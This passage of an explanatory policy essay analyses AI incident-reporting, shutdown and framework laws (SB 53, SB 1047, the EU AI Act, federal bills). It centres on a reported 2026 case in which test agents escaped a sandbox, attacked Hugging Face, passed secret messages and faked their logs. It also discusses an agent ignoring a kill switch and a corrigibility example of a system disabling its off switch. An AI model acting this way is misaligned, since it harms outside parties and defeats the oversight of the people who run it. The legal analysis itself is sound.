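The main argument for judging conduct is that courts have no other evidence. This is partly true of people as well. A jury can't see a defendant's intention to steal, so it infers it from acts such as disabling the alarm, wearing a mask and lying to the police. A model's actions leave similar evidence in logs and altered files. A rule about conduct also gives developers fairer notice, because they can watch what a model does and report what they find.

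Unlike a jury, investigators can run the same model thousands of times and change a single detail, such as whether anything suggests that people are watching. If the model falsifies its logs only when nothing suggests this, that is good evidence that the falsification isn't random. But a model may recognise the experiment, and its written reasoning may not reflect what determined its behaviour. Judges and juries, who have long experience of human motives, also have almost no experience of a model's.

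The objection to a conduct test is that it may apply too late. A scheming model has reason to behave well until misbehaviour would succeed, so the first reportable act might be irreversible. A developer could unintentionally make this worse by retraining a model every time its monitors catch a deception, because the deceptions that remain may be the ones the monitors can't detect.

Lawmakers can reduce the delay by requiring developers to report earlier conduct. LawAI proposes that California developers report near misses and any case in which a model circumvents their controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm results. These events are mostly observable, so a developer wouldn't have to decide whether the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The legislature may get to consider something similar, because California's Executive Order N-9-26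 directs a state agency to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control.

Earlier reporting would bring in more trivial cases. An agent that opens a file it was told to leave alone has circumvented a control, and a company running millions of agents might record thousands of such events a week. Officials could miss an important report among so many trivial ones. A threshold based on the importance of the control might help, since it would cover escaping an isolated test environment but not opening the wrong spreadsheet.

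Reporting rules based on conduct cannot cover a model that has not yet done anything wrong. For such a model, the law has to rely on risk assessments, which can use weaker evidence than a court would need to impose a penalty. A developer can add monitoring or delay a release because it takes seriously the possibility that its model has a hidden aim, without first proving that the aim exists.

A developer assessing its own product may have commercial reasons to find the evidence weak. The European Commission's code requires independent outside evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but doesn't require it to hire any.

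## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack as a test of the definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to an isolated environment. The agents escaped, reached the internet and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. A report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

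California's SB 53 had been in force for six months at the time of the attack. Its list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but OpenAI may have had no duty to report this attack to the state.

### The categories that require harm

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The LawAI analysis *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that three of them don't apply to the Hugging Face attack because each requires actual harm.

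One of these is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury. Published accounts of the attack describe stolen credentials and test answers but not stolen weights, and nobody was injured.

SB 53 also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The agents' conduct was of a kind the law lists, but the damage was far below its thresholds. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

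Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Most people would probably say that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, said the answer depended on factors such as whether a model was directed towards the objective it had been given and whether people could contain it. He declined to classify the attack until the company had finished its investigation. The agents are hard to classify by those factors because they were working on the task OpenAI had set them, but by means OpenAI had tried to rule out.

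Under SB 53 the question doesn't need an answer, because a late amendment added an injury requirement and nobody was hurt. Without that amendment, OpenAI would have had a much weaker argument for not reporting the incident.

### The deception clause

The remaining category, deception of the developer, doesn't require harm. Arnold and Llerena think the attack might meet some of the category's conditions but doubt that it meets all of them.

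Arnold and Llerena consider deception arguable. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information, but they may just have used every available means of solving the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR reported that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Developers rely on such logs to monitor their models, so faking them is about as clear an example of a deceptive technique as the clause could cover. An investigator would still want to know which entries the agents changed and whether the changes could have misled OpenAI's staff.

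SB 53's exclusion for evaluations is also disputed. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exclusion applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks inside a closed environment. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, developers would never have to report deception from tests in which they deliberately switch off a model's safeguards.

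Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Better hacking skills make a model potentially more harmful, but so do most other improvements, and a break-in that does limited damage is far less serious than mass injury. The state could reply that hundreds of agents had just attacked a real company without human direction, which is direct evidence about a danger that SB 53 lists.

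A state official told the August hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the attack. Because SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring the increase in risk, OpenAI could argue that the attack confirmed a known risk and didn't add to it.

The 15-day deadline also depends on what made the attack reportable. If it was reportable without the faked logs, the deadline passed by 5 August at the latest, because OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. If only the faked logs made it reportable, the 15 days arguably began when OpenAI learned of them, and that date isn't public. Arnold and Llerena object to the whole approach for a similar reason. Incident reports are supposed to produce the information needed to judge whether an event was deceptive or dangerous, but SB 53 requires a developer to make that judgement before it knows whether it must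 report.

### The state's answer on 10 August

*Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, records Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, asking whether California had received any reports through the online portal that the Office of Emergency Services (OES) runs for SB 53. Jonathan Snow, OES's deputy director for homeland security, replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

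Snow didn't explain which part of the definition he meant. Bauer-Kahan responded by listing the law's thresholds for computing, spending, casualties and damage, and neither of them mentioned deception. Snow also made his statement before METR published its findings about the logs. His statement is good evidence of how OES understood the law at the time, but it doesn't show whether the deception clause applied.

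Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, could take a different view. He opened an investigation into the attack and sued OpenAI in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, which is a separate issue from whether it should have reported the attacks.

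Snow called the attack and similar events at other companies "AI misalignment events", a term that SB 53's incident definition doesn't use. He stressed that they had no human attacker, and that the state knew about them only because the companies had chosen to disclose them.

The incidents at Anthropic are even harder to fit into SB 53. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats there, told the hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The test environment, run by an outside partner, had been left connected to the internet by mistake, so the models had not broken out of anything. The deception clause probably doesn't apply, because there was no barrier to subvert. Guru added that one of the models wasn't a frontier model. If it also falls outside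 SB 53's definition of that term, no incident involving only that model would be reportable.

### New York, the EU and the federal scheme

Arnold and Llerena say that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" exactly as California does. Neither law was in force in July. A similar attack after the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 would raise the same doubts, but the developer would have 72 hours to resolve them instead of 15 days.

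The RAISE Act as first passed defined reportable incidents more broadly. It covered a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack involved both, so New York would have had a stronger case for requiring a report under that version, which its legislature later replaced.

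The EU's rules are different. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
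- serious harm to property or the environment

The attack caused no known injury or irreversible disruption. "Serious harm to property" has no minimum value, so the Commission would have more room to argue that the attack qualifies than a Californian official facing a $1 billion threshold. Access to personal data might also count, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI had found no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face's customer data, which does not rule out some access.

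The EU's code of practice is easier to apply because an intrusion into another company's live systems plausibly counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days.

However, the attack happened during internal testing, and the AI Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market. One of the models involved was an unreleased OpenAI prototype, so it probably falls outside the Act. The duty could apply to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had placed it on the EU market by July, but a court would still have to decide whether an incident in a private test counts.

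It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. The Act protects confidential information that companies give to regulators, so the lack of a public announcement is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't report it. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets the Commission and EU governments share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. American officials could therefore learn about an incident at an American company from the EU.

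Executive Order 14409 offers even less certainty. A model that can find an unknown flaw and break into another company seems likely to be a "covered frontier model", but the published order doesn't require developers to report accidents. Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished framework asks participants to report them, and the agencies' deadline for finishing it fell after the attack. Federal officials may have learned of the attack anyway, since OpenAI told Bloomberg, according to KQED, that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

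### Whether the duty was too narrow

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that SB 53 left "gaping holes" in the information the state needed, because a cyberattack could be very serious without causing $1 billion of damage. Arnold and Llerena agree that the threshold is too high, especially since SB 53 requires so little detail in reports. They think the law could cover many more events with little extra burden and keep its narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

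Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary. This definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. It would also give developers new terms to dispute, since a company could claim that it had expected its model to misbehave. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have the power to refine the rules, which would help with this problem but make future rules less predictable for companies.

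Their other main criticism is that transparency laws focus on released models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were more capable than anything the public could use and had fewer safeguards. SB 53 partly addresses internal use through the risk summaries that large developers send OES, but a quarterly summary may arrive long after an attack. The public can't request the summaries either, because the codified law, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts them and incident reports from California's public records act.

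The state's defence is that the law worked as intended. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Governor Newsom's office added that the law was designed to be updated as threats changed. Even Bauer-Kahan thought that the companies' voluntary disclosures had probably been more helpful than reports under SB 53 would have been.

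The defence is right about the binding text but fits badly with the legislature's stated reasons for it. SB 53's findings describe timely reporting as a way to respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". That describes an early warning, but most of the reportable categories apply only after someone is hurt.

Voluntary disclosure was also less reliable than it first appeared. OpenAI explained its part in the attack only after Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion. The company then gave access to the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period starting on 26 June, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Reuters later linked the company to another incident in May that it had not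 disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

A mandatory report might not have revealed much more. Arnold and Llerena want reports to explain how the test environment was secured, how long the developer took to detect the breach and whether similar incidents had happened before. Under a broader definition without such requirements, the state would mostly learn that an incident had happened. Even that could be useful. Anthropic found its own three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

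State Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. He also told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because SB 1047's definition of a safety incident resembled New York's original one and required neither deception nor injury. But the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack did so under SB 1047 too.

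### Proposals to amend SB 53

OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law, saying in an August statement that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security and compromise confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, with particular attention to models' attempts to evade internal controls.

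These proposals address the stage at which the attack happened, but they mainly concern what developers do to prevent incidents, not which incidents they must report. They may also have been easy for OpenAI to support. In a later policy statement, OpenAI says it has already expanded monitoring during training and evaluations in which models use tools, so a legal requirement would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had done nothing.

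Accounts differ on how far OpenAI had changed its mind. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says the company strongly opposed SB 1047 and didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. Diario TI calls the August statement a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's letter to Newsom (OpenAI, 2025) asked for state rules consistent with national standards but never named SB 53. The company had also started praising state laws before the attack became public. On 15 July, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), presented them as steps towards a national standard in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

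At the August hearing, Snow said OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators on any needed changes. In September, Newsom issued an executive order asking state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces expanded incident reporting but doesn't list the new categories. CalMatters reports that the deadline for critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. A shorter deadline makes a clear definition more important, because two days isn't enough time for a developer to investigate whether its agents were being deceptive.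 Arnold and Llerena suggest that when quick reporting would interfere with containing an incident, the developer could first send a simple notice, then a full report once the situation was under control.

At an October hearing, some legislators also called for a wider, "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). State Senator Josh Becker announced a Frontier AI Safety Act the same month. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes duties in the bill to devote a share of research to safety, publish the amount and undergo independent verification, but no change to incident reporting.

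Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. If they don't act in time, the decision will pass to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). No amendment to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident appears to have passed by early December 2026.

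## From laboratory practice to legal duty: frameworks, shutdown and reasonable care

SB 53's reporting duty applies only after something has gone wrong. Its other main duty, to publish and follow a safety framework, applies beforehand and builds on what AI companies were already doing. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and, in its earlier versions, to provide assurance that the models were safe.

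### Scaling policies become statutory documents

Anthropic published its first "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. In these policies, a company names a dangerous capability, explains how it will test models for it, and promises certain safeguards once a model has it. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through culturing a pathogen until outside experts have tried and failed to get past the model's refusals. The company can put off expensive safeguards until it needs them, but it can also drop a promise that becomes inconvenient.

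SB 1047 would have required a similar document, called a "safety and security protocol". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 list of the bill's requirements, a developer had to write the protocol before training a model. The protocol had to name specific tests, describe when the developer would shut the model down and explain how the developer could change the protocol. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and send any changes to the protocol to a new state office within 10 business days.

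The bill required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Developers could choose their own tests, but the state could argue that the tests were too weak.

SB 53 kept the protocol but dropped that standard. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the new bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". The enacted law renamed the protocol a "frontier AI framework". According to AGORA's copy of the law, the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

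A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects. These include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer must publish the framework on its website. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must give reasons where it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

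The July draft required a description "in specific detail", but the enacted law requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A company could perhaps satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it hires them when senior managers think they would be useful.

Developers also set their own risk thresholds. Suppose one company adds safeguards as soon as a model gives novices any measurable help with a pathogen, while another waits until a model can guide them through every step. The same model could trigger safeguards at the first company but not at the second, and both companies would be following SB 53.

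The law became stricter in one respect during drafting. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish the document, and the enacted text adds that they must "comply with" it. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, but the penalty section doesn't mention them.

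### A switch and a system that accepts it

SB 1047's shutdown duty addressed a problem that researchers study as corrigibility. Suppose a system scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if someone switches it off first, which has a 20% chance of happening. Its expected score is 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. A system that maximises its score therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody trained it to preserve itself.

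The designer could also award 1 point for being switched off. The system would then gain nothing by disabling the switch, but it would have no reason to keep the switch working either. If the award were more than 1 point, the system would gain by getting itself switched off. Current language models don't simply maximise a score, so the example describes an incentive that training might create and doesn't predict how any particular model will behave.

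SB 1047 did not try to regulate that incentive, but it required developers, before training began, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any modified copies under their control. A state inspector could ask a company to demonstrate this ability, whereas nobody has a reliable test of whether a model will accept being switched off when the stakes are high.

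The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train a covered model. This second means of shutdown would have worked even if the developer refused to act or had lost control of its systems.

Neither switch would have stopped copies that other people had already downloaded. The committee presented this as an advantage, assuring open-source developers that their models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". It is also a serious safety gap, which would appear again if a closed model copied itself to machines outside the developer's control.

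A shutdown switch is also of little use if nobody knows when to press it. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. On those facts, even a perfect switch would have been pressed too late, and better monitoring would have mattered more.

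The Tom's Hardware article *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that an OpenAI agent in another incident "failed to respond" when the company activated a kill switch. The article gives no details, so the agent may have resisted or the switch may have been faulty. A faulty switch would breach a shutdown duty like SB 1047's. If the agent resisted a working switch, the developer might have formally met the duty and still had a system it could not correct.

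SB 53 has no shutdown duty. In July 2025 the committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but the enacted law omits this requirement. A framework must cover the response to critical safety incidents and the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. A company may discuss shutdown under either heading but doesn't have to. In 2026 Governor Newsom issued an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

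### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed shutdown proposal now in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would make the Homeland Security Secretary issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack. But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its sponsors had evidently started work on it before then.

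The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though the request would not suspend the order, and it could go to a federal appeals court. The maximum penalty would be $20 million for each day the company disobeyed.

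Covered incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. This category is close to the researchers' concern about corrigibility, but it is defined by conduct and doesn't specify who or what must interfere. It would seem to cover sabotage of the switch by an employee as well as by a model.

Another kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". This is nearly how researchers define misalignment, so the customer-service model that learned to close tickets without reading them might count as out of control, even though any engineer could switch it off. The bill's examples are more serious, such as subverting a monitoring system or gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights. But the bill introduces them with "including", so a court might not treat the list as complete.

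The definition would also require officials to establish what goal a system was pursuing, a requirement SB 53's drafters mostly avoided. The listed examples would help, because investigators can check whether a system has changed its safety restrictions without permission. In an unlisted case, they would have to infer the goal from the system's behaviour.

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still undergoing "structured testing", which the bill does not define.

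Shutting down a widely used system can itself cause harm. If hospitals used a model to schedule operations and manage drug supplies, switching it off without warning might endanger patients. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider such disruption, along with milder measures such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. Having a backup also addresses one part of the gradual loss of human influence, because an off switch gives people little control over a system they depend on too heavily to shut down.

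Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's lead sponsor, warned in a press release quoted by Nextgov that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention". His bill would ensure that companies had a shutdown switch and that officials could order them to use it, but preventing models from resisting shutdown would remain a research problem.

### From assurance to care to disclosure

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" about the outcome. Auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence. In August 2024 legislators replaced this requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which is based on what a careful person in the same position would have done.

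Suppose a developer runs every test known to the field, fixes the problems it finds and releases a model with a dangerous flaw that no existing test could detect. The developer has probably taken reasonable care. It is much less certain that it could honestly have given reasonable assurance, because the field may have no tests good enough to justify high confidence. This is a realistic worry for misalignment, because current tests are poor at distinguishing an aligned agent from a misaligned one. A strict reading of the assurance standard might have prevented anyone from releasing the most capable models. The care standard would have let a developer release a model of uncertain safety if the developer's precautions were as good as anyone could reasonably expect.

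Courts often look to industry practice when they decide what care is reasonable, so if every developer tests poorly, a poor test may seem reasonable. Courts can still find a whole industry careless, but a judge would need confidence to do that in a field where the experts disagree.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". But he asked for a firmer empirical basis and objected that the bill focused on the largest models, when smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only models above a computing threshold, and differs from the vetoed bill mainly in requiring much less of their developers.

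Maximum penalties also fell from SB 1047 to SB 53. The June version of SB 1047 set penalties of up to 10% of what the developer had spent on the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. Since the bill applied to models with computing costs above $100 million, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

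The committee's July 2025 analysis explains why disclosure appealed to legislators. It quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that early rules based on thin evidence might be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence might leave society unprepared. A disclosure law is a way to collect evidence in the meantime, though the case for it is weaker if the first clear evidence is a disaster.

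SB 53 retains traces of the older standard. The legislature's last finding is that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The finding isn't binding, but the act leaves duties under other laws in place, so a person injured by a model could still sue for negligence. A published framework might help the plaintiff, because a company that had described a precaution as necessary and then skipped it would struggle to argue that reasonable care didn't require it. But a negligence suit normally requires that someone has already been hurt, whereas the Attorney General can enforce a framework before then.

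### A company's own words

The first public allegation that a company had broken its framework came in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to stop a model with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

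OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in proxy tests, and that its own experts agreed. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous", said it had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report, and acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy.

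The Midas Project countered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Both groups want strict enforcement and OpenAI wants to avoid a penalty, so none of the three is a neutral reader. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public ruling on the complaint or any other alleged breach of a published framework.

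SB 53 excuses false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. To resolve the dispute, a court would have to decide what the framework required, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether ambiguous wording should be read in favour of the company that wrote it or the public that relied on it. If courts favoured the company, developers would have an incentive to write vague frameworks.

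The complaint also shows how a company's own framework can bring alignment into the law. SB 53 doesn't use the word "misalignment" or require any particular safeguard against it, but it does require large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI chose to promise safeguards against misalignment in its framework, so that promise became legally enforceable.

Under SB 53, a developer may also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. On a literal reading, it could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new framework three weeks later. It couldn't claim in the meantime to be following the old version, because the law forbids misleading statements about compliance, and the developer's transparency report for the model would have to summarise the steps it took under the framework.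 These rules make the change visible, but no official can refuse it.

The same rules discourage ambitious promises. A company that commits to ten difficult tests gives the Attorney General ten possible violations, while a rival that commits to "appropriate testing" gives almost none. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called SB 53's floor very low because a company mainly has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. Customers, employees and journalists may still punish a company for a weak framework. Employees who assess these risks can also report a breach to the Attorney General, and SB 53 forbids retaliation against them.

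A company can also be held to its public statements under laws other than SB 53. The first page of California's November lawsuit against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, although unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, but that it missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely.

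If the state won such an order, a judge would have to decide what safe testing involves, much as a court applying SB 1047's standard of care would have done. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

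### Auditing compliance and auditing adequacy

An outside auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, or whether the framework is good enough. An audit that checks only compliance would catch a developer that ran six of the ten tests it promised, but not a developer that promised one useless test and ran it.

In July 2025, the California committee proposed yearly compliance audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but SB 53 as enacted doesn't include them. Illinois's SB 315 does require independent audits. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct, and its SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. CBS News reported around the start of October 2026 that Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, but it didn't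 name them.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require both kinds of audit. A "large frontier developer", with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to publish a framework that met federal minimum requirements and hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance. The spending test would cover many companies that have raised billions from investors but don't yet earn enough to count as large under SB 53.

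"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their frameworks were adequate, including for models they used only internally. The organization would report at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the organization how it was correcting any problems.

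| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025, with proposed amendments | SB 53 as enacted | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Frontier AI framework |
| Standard for its contents | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | None | None | Federal minimum requirements |
| Shutdown | Capability required | Disclosure of any capability | Not mentioned | Federal emergency orders |
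| Outside audits | From 2028 | Compliance, from 2030 | Not required | Compliance yearly; adequacy for very large developers |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% | Not yet specified | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |

Very large developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which would give the verifiers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and would let the Commerce Department revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified proved unsafe. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophe occurred, except over wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without that protection, since one mistake could bankrupt them, but the protection would make losing the licence the main penalty for careless verification.

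Industry has objected to the audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* relays a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would replace a patchwork of state rules. Some companies may consider a single standard worth the cost of the audits.

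For the largest companies, the bill would restore the kind of substantive standard that California gave up. Verifiers would judge whether safeguards ensured that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. Under this test, unlike under SB 53's thresholds, a risk to everyone's life would count for more than an equally likely risk to 51 people.

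But the bill's definition could be more lenient than reasonable care. Suppose a model is expected to bring $40 billion in benefits and carries a catastrophic risk with an expected cost of $5 billion, and a $10 million filter would halve that risk. A careful developer would install the filter. Under the bill's definition, the model could pass without it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a verifier might have to decide whether a developer's profits can offset a danger to the public.

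The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, this order could come before an incident, and it could stop development or internal use as well as public access. It would normally cover versions people had made by modifying the model's weights. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them, but probably not a stranger running a downloaded copy on a private computer.

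## "Safety" or "security": naming institutes and laws across languages

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", while the title of Executive Order 14409 ends with "Innovation and Security". In English, "safety" usually concerns harm that a system causes by accident or through its own behaviour, such as a crash caused by a car's faulty brakes. "Security" concerns attackers and hostile use, such as a thief unlocking the car with a copied radio signal. German, Spanish and Chinese each have one everyday word for both, so translators often can't reproduce an English drafter's choice between the two.

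### Where the English line falls

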